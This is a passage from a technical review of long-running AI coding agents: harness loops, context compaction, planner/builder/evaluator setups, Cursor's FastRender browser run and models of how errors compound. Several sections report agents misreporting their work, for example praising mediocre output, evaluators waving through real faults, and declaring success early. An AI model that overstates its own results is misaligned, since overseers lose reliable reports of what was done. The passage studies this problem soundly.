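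Dong and Shigida's experiment is the clearest case of separate attempts doing better than one long run. They compared one agent run, three shorter agent runs and many single answers without tools on 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces, spending up to $2 per problem on each method. The single answers solved the most problems at every level of spending. These problems suit that method unusually well, because each answer is a short program and the site's judge immediately identifies a correct one. Single answers would not work for a task like rebuilding gotree, which is too large a program to write in one reply.

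### Harness-of-Harness

Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, tested whether a better-organised loop gets more out of the same model. Their system runs an existing coding agent in three roles, and each round has three steps:

1. A planner reads the specification and the last test report, then chooses a few related changes and states how to check them.
2. A developer makes the changes to the existing program and tests them along the way.
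3. A tester examines a read-only copy and records which behaviour works, which fails and which lacks evidence.

The agents never see the benchmark's scores, and the researchers report the version that exists after a fixed number of rounds rather than picking the best one. The selection effect therefore can't inflate these results.

The comparison covers three pairs of harness and model. GameCraft-Bench asks for a playable game, ProgramBench asks the agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy without source code, and FrontierSWE contains the long engineering projects mentioned earlier. Each cell shows the score of one ordinary run, followed by the score after three rounds:

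| Harness and model | GameCraft-Bench (0–100) | FrontierSWE (mean reward) | ProgramBench (% of tests passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 0.31 → 0.54 | 60.4 → 66.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 45.3 → 57.6 |
| Pi, MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 0.26 → 0.55 | 35.8 → 52.7 |

Yan and colleagues ran each condition only once per task on GameCraft-Bench and FrontierSWE. Three of the 15 FrontierSWE tasks account for nearly three quarters of GPT-5.5's gain there, and the ordinary run scored zero on two of those three. A second ordinary run might have narrowed the gap.

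The researchers continued the GPT-5.5 runs on FrontierSWE to ten rounds, then compared the ordinary run and the ten successive versions from the loop only with one another. A version's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. The rate was 27.33% for the ordinary run, 39.33% after three rounds, 76.00% after nine and 72.67% after ten. (The paper's introduction gives 22% as the starting point, but its results section gives 27.33%.) Because a tiny improvement counts as a full win, these rates show that later versions usually beat earlier ones, but not by how much.

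To find out whether computing alone explains the gains, Yan and colleagues also let the ordinary agent continue. After each pass they told it to keep developing and testing the game. These are the GameCraft-Bench results with GPT-5.5, with the average tokens per task in millions:

| Development passes | Ordinary agent | Tokens | Harness-of-Harness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 2.59 | 59.7 | 2.88 |
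| 2 | 55.0 | 4.56 | 64.8 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 6.33 | 71.5 | 8.41 |

One round of the loop beat three ordinary passes with less than half as many tokens, and two rounds also beat them with fewer tokens. This is good evidence that more computing alone does not explain the result. It is weaker evidence that running longer helps, because the loop already had about ten points of its final 13-point lead after the first round. The planner had not yet received a test report, so this early lead probably came from the written plan and the developer's instructions. Between the first and third passes, both setups gained a little over two points per million tokens, but only the ordinary agent's gains were shrinking.

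Another experiment tested continuity more directly by making the developer rebuild the game from scratch in every round, while the planner still received the test reports. The final score fell from 71.5 to 63.7, and token use rose from 8.41 million to 11.12 million. Withholding the test reports from the planner lowered the score by 6.3 points. Later rounds therefore built on earlier ones. Yan and colleagues did not run the equivalent of the 59% test, which would compare the loop with the best of several independent runs.

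A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues let models rewrite their own harness between attempts. On Terminal-Bench, this did no better than plain repeated attempts, but on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unfamiliar rules, rewriting the harness for each game beat ordinary revision by 80% at the same budget.

### Stopping too early, and carrying on too long

The ordinary agent in Yan and colleagues' control received only a generic request to continue, but a more useful instruction can make a large difference. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that rebuild programs from ProgramBench. On atlas, a database tool, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after an hour with 81.7% of the hidden tests passing. When the researchers made it continue to four hours, it reached 91.1%. When they instead told it at the start to explore the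 original program's behaviour before writing any code, it reached 91.5%. These are single runs, and two runs of the same setup typically differed by about seven points, so the near tie may be a coincidence. Still, some of the apparent benefit of three more hours may come from checking properly.

Newer models need less prompting to keep checking. On 16 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for an average of 32 minutes before stopping on its own and passed 56.4% of the tests, while GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 67 minutes and passed 73.5%. The instruction to explore first raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points, though the median gain was 1.3, and it didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol. Models thus seem to differ in how readily they keep working, but GPT-6.1 Sol may also be a better programmer.

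Extra computing alone helped little in this study. Lyu and colleagues let the main agent delegate work to other agents running in parallel. On 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, this raised the average score by 1 to 5 points but cost about three times as much. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well.

Lyu and colleagues also separated the benefit of keeping the code from that of keeping the conversation. They took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours, by which time its progress had slowed, and continued the work in two ways. One agent resumed the old session, while the other started with an empty conversation and cleared it again every three hours. The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, and the two approaches ended about level in five of them, so most of what was worth keeping was evidently in the code.

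A long history can hold an agent back. In one example from *LLM4LLM* (2026), GPT-5.4 could try 15 candidate versions to speed up a GPU program that took 8.23 milliseconds. Without restarts, its best version took 8.01 milliseconds. When it could restart with a short list of what it had learned, its best version took 1.42 milliseconds, because it abandoned a design it had been repairing and combined more of the work into one step. This is one illustrative case, so it can't show how often restarts help.

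Lyu and colleagues' fresh sessions finished clearly ahead in only one comparison, in which GPT-6.1 Sol was rebuilding delta, a program that displays the differences between files. The resumed session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wider range of features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

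## How does an agent keep working after its context window fills up?

When an agent's context window fills up, the code it has written is still on disk, but the agent may forget what it has read, what it has tried and ruled out, and what it was about to do. The harness can summarise this history, start a fresh agent with notes, or have the agent record its plan and progress in files as it works.

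### One agent at the limit

Suppose an agent with a 200,000-token window is making a program faster, and after 150 tool calls the window is nearly full. The agent has rewritten the search function and discovered that the tests pass only while a local server is running. It tried a cache but dropped it because the results were out of date. It also suspects that the program spends too long reading files, but it hasn't measured this yet.

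In compaction, the harness has the model summarize the older messages, then replaces them with the summary. The same agent continues with a much shorter history. The new search function remains in the code, but the other facts survive only if the summary includes them correctly. If the summary omits why the cache failed, the agent may build the cache again. If it states the suspicion about file reading as fact, the agent may spend an hour on the wrong part of the program.

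In a context reset, the harness ends the session and starts a fresh agent with the task, the code and a handover note. The fresh agent cannot see the old conversation, so it depends even more on the note.

The agent can also keep a plan and a progress log in files from the start. It would then have noted the problem with the cache when it dropped it, while the evidence was still in its context. The log survives both compaction and a reset, and the agent can reread it at any time, but it helps only if the agent keeps it up to date.

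The basic weakness of a summary, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, is that the model has to write it before it knows what later steps will need. Each further compaction works on what the previous one left, so it can't recover what was lost and may lose more. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to remember a growing series of coin tosses. A fixed-size summary must eventually lose some of the results, but the agent doesn't need them all in its context window as long as it can look up the one it wants.

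### How much compaction loses

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured the damage from a single compaction. It took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs, and cut one successful run of each task at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length. Twelve models each compressed the history before the cut to about a tenth of its size. The agent then continued from each summary, with no more actions than the successful run had needed. It finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models.

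The agent finished about 74% of the coding tasks but only 43% of the web research tasks, where most of what it had learned was in the conversation. To see how much the files alone preserved, Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue coding tasks without any history. These are the percentages of coding tasks it finished:

| Point of the cut | Original files, no history | Current files, no history | Current files and a summary |
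|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
| 75% | 15.6 | 71.9 | 86.1 |

Late in a run, the files held most of the progress, and a summary added another 14 points. At the 25% mark, a summary didn't help.

The failed runs showed mistakes like the two in the example above. The agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary omitted something critical. Summaries that presented a guess as settled were more common in runs that stopped early (56.7%) than in runs that used up their actions (46.0%).

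These results probably overstate the harm in ordinary use. The coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, far too few to need compaction, and the agent had no spare actions for rereading files. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) let agents reread what they needed. On SWE-bench Verified, the model Kimi K2.6 solved 73.9% of problems with its full history and 73.3% when the harness compacted it at 32,000 tokens.

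Their method deletes long tool outputs rather than summarising the context. It shortens each tool call to its essentials, such as the command and the file name, so that the agent can repeat the call if it needs the output again. At the next compaction, it discards the previous compacted block instead of compressing it again.

Compaction made a much bigger difference on KernelBench Level 3, the set of 50 GPU problems that Z.ai also used. Nguyen and colleagues gave Kimi K2.7 a budget of 200 steps per problem. Without compaction, 98% of the runs filled the 256,000-token window and ended early, after a median of 99 steps, and the average speedup was 1.30x. With compaction, it was 2.23x after 200 steps and 3.58x after 400. (The hardware and rules differ from Z.ai's, so these speedups aren't comparable with GLM-5.1's.)

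They also compared four ways of shortening the history, each with 400 steps:

| Method | Average speedup | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest messages | 2.86x | $21.52 |
| Summarise | 3.47x | $8.10 |
| Clear old tool outputs, then summarise if necessary | 3.33x | $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 3.58x | $8.32 |

Dropping the oldest messages costs the most because it keeps changing the start of the prompt, so the cache can't be reused. The other three speedups are too close together to rank the methods with confidence. On this task, having some way to continue mattered more than which method the harness used.

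### Why Anthropic restarted its agents

Compaction was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Anthropic reports that the model began to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety" (InfoQ, 2026). Compaction kept the same agent going, so the behavior could persist. A context reset solved the problem by starting a fresh agent with an empty window.

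Anthropic's harness had one agent turn the request into a list of features. Later agents built one feature at a time and left notes for the next session. According to AI Engineer (2026), the files they shared included the feature list, which marked the features that had passed their tests, a progress file and a start-up script. The code was in Git, which stores its earlier versions. Restarting agents made the harness more complicated and added tokens and delays to every run.

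### A 25-hour run with four files

OpenAI's 25-hour Codex run shows how far a single agent can get with good notes. Before the run, the developer set up four files:

- **A specification** set out the goals, the limits and what the finished design tool had to do.
- **A plan** listed the milestones and recorded decisions, so that Codex would not keep reversing them.
- **A set of working instructions** told Codex to keep its changes small and its notes up to date.
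- **A status log** recorded what was finished, what came next and which problems remained.

Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, could reread these files whenever it needed them. It built a design tool with live collaboration, layers, comments, version history and export. The developer describes the result as testable but not ready for production.

The developer credits the files with keeping the agent on course. That is plausible, but OpenAI reports only one run and no comparison without the files. We also don't know how often Codex filled its context window, because its token total may include text that it read repeatedly.

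### Agents that judge their own work

An agent can have a perfect record of its work and still misjudge the work's quality. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks whose results could be checked.

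Anthropic's remedy was to have a separate agent judge the work. In its harness for building whole applications, a planner expands a short request into a specification, a builder writes the program, and an evaluator tests it. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agree on the criteria for finishing it, of which one stage had 27. The evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would and scores it on measures such as functionality and code quality. The stage fails if any score falls below a fixed threshold.

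A separate evaluator can still be too lenient. In early runs, it found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. An Anthropic engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable. Anthropic still found it much easier to make the evaluator strict than to make the builder critical of its own work.

In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 received a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Working alone, it produced an editor that looked reasonable, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features.

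*PARC* (Orimo, Kurata et al., 2025) used a similar check with Sonnet 4.5 on scientific simulations, assessing each piece of work in a separate context. In a study of a battery material, the check flagged an irregular result, and the agent repeated several stages under stricter conditions. Orimo and colleagues believe the project would almost certainly have failed without such checks, but they did not run it without them.

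Newer models made parts of Anthropic's harness unnecessary. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and relied on compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The builder then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

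The evaluator still found serious gaps in that program. For example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone. As models improve, fewer tasks need one, so each new model is a reason to retest the harness.

### Ledger

Notes and summaries depend on a model to write them accurately. Ledger, a system presented in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026), instead uses ordinary software to keep part of the record. It works alongside an existing harness and tracks which parts of each file the agent has seen, which files it has changed and which commands it has run.

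Suppose the agent reads a file and then edits it. Ledger counts the edit and marks the earlier reading as possibly out of date. Before each step, it adds a short, current overview of this kind to the end of the prompt. It also checks each command that the agent proposes:

- If the agent asks to reread a file that hasn't changed, Ledger points it to the earlier output, provided that the output is still in the context window.
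- If the agent reruns a test without having edited anything, Ledger allows it but adds a note that this may repeat earlier work.
- If Ledger can't interpret a command, it lets the command run.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested Ledger on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified:

| Harness and model | Solved without Ledger | Solved with Ledger | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5 mini | 56.2% | 64.2% | −28.9% |
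| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 81.0% | −31.8% |
| Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 74.8% | 78.2% | −24.4% |

They tested the overview and the command check separately with mini-swe-agent. Using MiniMax M2.5, the agent solved 379 problems with neither, 385 with the overview, 402 with the check, and 405 with both. The overview saved more work, cutting model calls by about 30%. With GPT-5 mini, either part alone produced almost all of the gain from using both.

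The researchers ran each setup only once per problem, though the gains are statistically significant. The short runs are a bigger limitation. Without Ledger, mini-swe-agent called GPT-5 mini about 20 times per problem and MiniMax M2.5 about 60 times. Agents probably repeat themselves more over thousands of calls, which would give Ledger more to prevent, but the researchers did not test this. Ledger also can't restore an output that compaction has removed, so the agent has to read the file again.

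### Loops that restart the agent

A harness can also keep a run going after the agent declares that it has finished. It does this with an outer loop, which treats the agent's final message as the end of a round, not the end of the run:

1. The harness starts an agent with the task and the current files.
2. The agent works until it stops.
3. The harness checks a condition, such as whether all the tests pass.
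4. If the condition isn't met and some of the budget remains, the harness starts another round.

An agent can keep working through restarts or repeated rounds, and developers call a simple version of this the "Ralph Wiggum" method. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build such an agent in an evening with a short shell script and a task file. Z.ai's desktop run and the 12-hour *EdgeBench* runs also used restarts or repeated rounds. Harness-of-Harness adds a planner and a tester to each round.

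The condition in step 3 largely determines how long the run lasts and what it achieves. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a Huawei harness with three verdicts: continue, complete and blocked. Limits on time, attempts or resources are separate, so a tester can tell whether the agent finished, got stuck or reached a limit. The verdict can come from the working agent, a separate assessor or both. Anthropic's findings are a reason not to rely on the working agent alone, since a loop that accepts the agent's praise of its own work will end too early.

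### Cursor's planners, workers and judges

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, extended these ideas to many agents when it built its web browser, called FastRender. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, its engineer Wilson Lin describes several designs that failed:

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent, with repeated requests to keep going | It lost track of its work and announced success far too early. |
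| Equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file | They blocked one another's access to the file, and 20 agents did the work of one to three. |
| A planner, a lead agent with workers, and a judge | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not adapt to new problems. |
| A lead agent that also did the planning, without a judge | It took on too many roles, stopped delegating and claimed to have finished early. |

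The agents with equal status also made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts of the browser, because none of them was responsible for the whole. This continued after Lin removed the locks on the shared file.

In the final design, a main planner divides the project into tasks and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends back a handover note with its results, concerns and any departures from the plan. The planner uses these notes to decide what comes next, so it doesn't need to follow the workers' conversations.

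Cursor's two accounts differ on the judge. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin describes a judge that decided after each cycle whether to continue, and says fresh starts were still necessary to stop agents from drifting. In the later account, Cursor says it removed the judge because agents had become reasonably good at following instructions to the end. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and combined the workers' output, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

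During its week-long run, the system made about 10 million tool calls without human intervention. About 2,000 agents were working at the peak, Lin said in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). The first announcement gave the browser's size as more than one million lines of code, while later reports gave it as three million.

Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser would not build and that none of the last 100 versions built cleanly. Cursor soon added working instructions. The programmer Simon Willison then ran the browser and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that pages were legible and mostly correct, with obvious display errors.

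The broken versions were partly deliberate. When Lin required every change to be free of errors, many agents worked on the same small faults and progress slowed sharply. So he allowed a small, steady rate of errors, which other agents usually fixed soon after. This may be a sensible way to run hundreds of agents, but someone still has to produce a working version at the end, and Cursor announced the project before anyone had.

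The browser was also less complete and less original than the phrase "from scratch" suggests. JavaScript, which many websites need, was switched off in the demonstration for Willison because the agents had not finished supporting it. The agents had also used existing software for some page layouts. Lin blamed his instructions, which did not specify what outside software the agents could use.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (February 2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The company, which sells code analysis, estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It also equates the code to about 110 person-years of work, but that figure is based on the amount of code the agents wrote, including any that a better design would not need.

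In late January, Willison (2026) described a basic browser engine that one engineer built with one agent in three days, using 20,000 lines of code. Unlike Cursor's agents, this one had a skilled person directing it, so the comparison is weak evidence about autonomous work. It does suggest that a basic browser engine doesn't need a million lines of code or 2,000 agents.

Cursor's agents spent more than three weeks moving part of the company's own product from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. The new version passed Cursor's automated checks, though Lin said it still needed careful review.

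### One model, several scores

Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 no longer needed context resets to keep working, but Lin at Cursor preferred GPT-5.2 and found that Opus 4.5 stopped early and took shortcuts. Both findings may be right, since the two companies used different harnesses and tasks and compared Opus 4.5 with different models.

*openJiuwen* offers a more direct comparison. It groups the SWE-bench Verified problems by how long a person would need to fix them, and gives results for Opus 4.5 in two harnesses at the same reasoning setting:

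| Human time | Problems | mini-swe-agent | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 74.7% | 81.2% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 35.7% | 52.4% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The harness made little difference on the easiest problems but changed the score by 17 points on those that take a person one to four hours. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because it amounts to only seven problems and openJiuwen's developers ran their own harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 80.4% in the Terminus 2 harness and 84.0% in openJiuwen, again at the same reasoning setting.

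The KernelBench results provide stronger evidence about long runs, because the model, the rest of the harness and the 200-step limit stayed the same. A tester who saw only Kimi K2.7's result without compaction would have concluded that the model could make little further progress after about 100 steps.

A long-run score depends on both the model and the harness, so giving every model the same harness makes a comparison easier to interpret, but not necessarily fair. For example, resets helped Sonnet 4.5, but they would use extra time and tokens with Opus 4.5, which largely doesn't have the problem they solve. A tester can instead adapt the harness to each model, but then the scores also depend on how well the tester adapts it.

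## Why do long runs go wrong?

Every extra step gives an agent another chance to make a mistake. Whether a long run succeeds depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes, but more on what happens after them.

### When every step has to work

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps succeed is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of success rises to $0.9999^{1000}$, or 90%.

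An agent that made a tenth as many errors would do equally well, but repairing errors is usually easier. A compiler or a test can expose an error within seconds, while a tenfold gain in accuracy probably needs a better model. Accuracy alone also isn't enough over thousands of steps. GLM-5.1 made 6,000 tool calls in its vector-database run, and at 99.9% accuracy per call, the chance of getting them all right would be about 0.25%. The run succeeded because the model could recover from its bad versions.

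*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same arithmetic makes small gains in accuracy more valuable than they look. An agent that never repairs its errors has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, though the agent could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

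The calculation assumes that any error is fatal, but how often that is true varies a lot between tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covered 10,664 runs and found that success fell roughly as it would if errors were independent, but much faster on some tasks than on others. It fell fastest on tasks where one misapplied edit made every later step wrong, however well the model reasoned afterwards. The type of task affected success almost as much as the choice of model.

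Errors may also make further errors more likely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have solved $0.758^4$, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent.

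That holds for some of the models, but the averages suggest the opposite. Together, the ten models solved 76.3% of the short tasks and 50.5% of the long ones, compared with the 34% that the same calculation gives for long tasks. They did slightly better on the very long tasks, solving 52.1%. Averaging over strong and weak models explains some of the difference, but the stronger models probably also recovered from some of their errors.

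### A half-life for agents

It's hard to count the steps in a real task, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

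where $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of the two-day tasks.

Under the model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the task length to about a tenth.

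Ord compared the model with METR's results on 170 tasks. Its curves fit about as well as METR's, which have one more adjustable parameter, but Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data.

People's success rates did not fit a constant half-life. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where the model predicts 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the figures might mix people of different ability.

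In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had added a number $k$ to the formula:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is the original model. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Every AI model in the analysis had a $k$ below 1, most around 0.6, while people had a $k$ of about 0.37.

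This greatly changes estimates of high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a $k$ of 0.6 lowers the 80% horizon from about 5 hours to 2.4, and the 99% horizon from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. It also raises the predicted success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, from 25% to 35% at 32 hours. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better, but its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 should measure that directly on short tasks, because the 50% horizon is a very poor guide to it.

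### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

A $k$ below 1 can appear even when the risk of failure stays constant within each task, so it doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail after the first hour.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The average success rate falls from 75% on one-hour tasks to 52% on four-hour tasks, but only to 47% on eight-hour tasks. The curve flattens even though the agent's hourly risk of failure on any given task stays constant, because the agent already fails nearly all of the hard four-hour tasks and still completes nearly all of the easy eight-hour ones.

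*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem affects the analysis that changed Ord's mind. A time-horizon curve can't rule out a constant failure rate within each task, or even a rising one, however precise the data are. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two one-hour runs carry as much risk as one two-hour run. The two-run horizon, the task length at which both runs succeed half the time, should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon. It should be less than half if the risk falls during a task, and more than half if the risk rises.

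Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the leading models in the newer of two releases, the typical estimate implies a two-run horizon of about 70% of the ordinary one, which suggests a rising risk. No model showed a statistically clear fall in risk, but the evidence for a rise disappeared in the newer release when Zhao kept only the tasks METR had timed people doing. The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer.

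Long tasks may be harder from the start. In *Beyond pass@1*, DeepSeek V3's rate of early failures rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones. To separate difficulty from length, researchers would need to cut the same task to several lengths and run agents repeatedly at each. Until then, the half-life is a useful rule of thumb for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but weak evidence about how agents fail.

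### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly, with a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every answer right through turn 15. The models also became less accurate from one turn to the next.

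To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They checked whether the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone barely affected their accuracy. But they made more new errors as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

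A model is more likely to make mistakes when its context already contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Larger models performed better in long conversations but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer rather than continue the text, or because the conversation no longer contained their earlier reasoning. Telling models to recheck their work was less effective, because they made mistakes in the checks or the checks filled the context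 window. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, but that works only on tasks like this one, where the latest total contains everything the model needs.

Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without reasoning, couldn't add more than six. These results are for 2025 models, and a coding agent would normally write a short program to do the sum.

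Real agents sometimes fail in a similar way, repeating failed actions or building new plans on earlier misjudgements. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on an online shopping test and 48% in a simulated household. They acknowledge that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such runs were correct.

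Some newer studies still find the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with seven open-weight models, then asked the models multiple-choice science questions. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated an error from the conversation. With four options, a random wrong choice would match a single earlier error a third of the time.

Whether seeing its own failed code hurts a model seems to depend on the model's size. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) had small models retry short programming problems up to eight times. Models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters did worse when they could see their failed program than when they started again without it. Seeing solutions to other problems did no harm, so the extra text was not the cause. At 7 billion parameters the disadvantage disappeared, and the model did slightly better when it could see its failed attempt.

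Some newer models still self-condition, but most of the evidence comes from small or open-weight models. These studies didn't test the leading coding models of late 2026. Those models reason before they act, which removed the effect in Sinha and colleagues' test, but they may still be vulnerable in long, messy runs.

Reminders can cause errors as well as prevent them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on a long series of records. The models had to keep a count and recognise any record they had seen before. Irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every run. When the harness repeated the rules before each step, recognition errors appeared in every run within 25 steps. A list of the records already seen reduced these errors. Harness designers should therefore test even correct reminders before relying on them.

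### Runs that fail near the start

Many failed coding runs never get far enough for errors to build up. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours on average. It drew the tasks from about 1,000 university assignments and real workflows, excluding those that Codex already handled well. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the best success rate, at 16.7%.

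Feng and colleagues also measured how many of the required checks each run passed. Among runs that didn't meet all the requirements, about half of those by Codex and Claude Code passed fewer than 30% of the checks, as did around 70% of those by the open-weight models. The researchers conclude that most failures happen early.

A low score doesn't prove this, because the checks measure progress through the requirements, not time. An agent could score low because its last edit broke a mostly finished program. But the running times support the researchers' view. Opus 4.6 averaged 18 minutes and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 9, so these agents had little time for a slow decline.

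Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found few simple coding mistakes. Many agents made a superficial fix, ran the same command, got the same error and tried again until they ran out of steps. Others rewrote correct code when the fault was in the computer's setup.

Agents can also repeat themselves after finding the right file. A 2025 study of agents fixing software bugs (Majgaonkar et al., cited by Wang et al., who built Ledger) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones, yet in 72% to 81% of the failures the agent had already identified the file it needed to change.

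A good plan helped a great deal on LongCLI-Bench. The table shows the success rates and average times when agents worked alone, when they had three rounds with test feedback, and when a person gave them a plan without any code:

| Agent | Alone | Three rounds with feedback | Plan from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.0% in 9 min | 40.0% in 27 min | 41.7% in 11 min |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 16.7% in 18 min | 55.0% in 44 min | 58.3% in 15 min |

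With only 20 tasks, the small differences between the last two columns mean little. But the plan achieved about the same result in less than half the time. Some of the benefit may come from the person's knowledge of the solution, which an agent writing its own plan would lack.

### Stopping early and losing track of the whole

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) shows another way for a run to end too soon. Agents received an empty folder and a long description of a Python library, and had to build the library without seeing its tests. Across 104 libraries, the best agent passed 40.2% of the tests on average. No model passed every test for more than five libraries.

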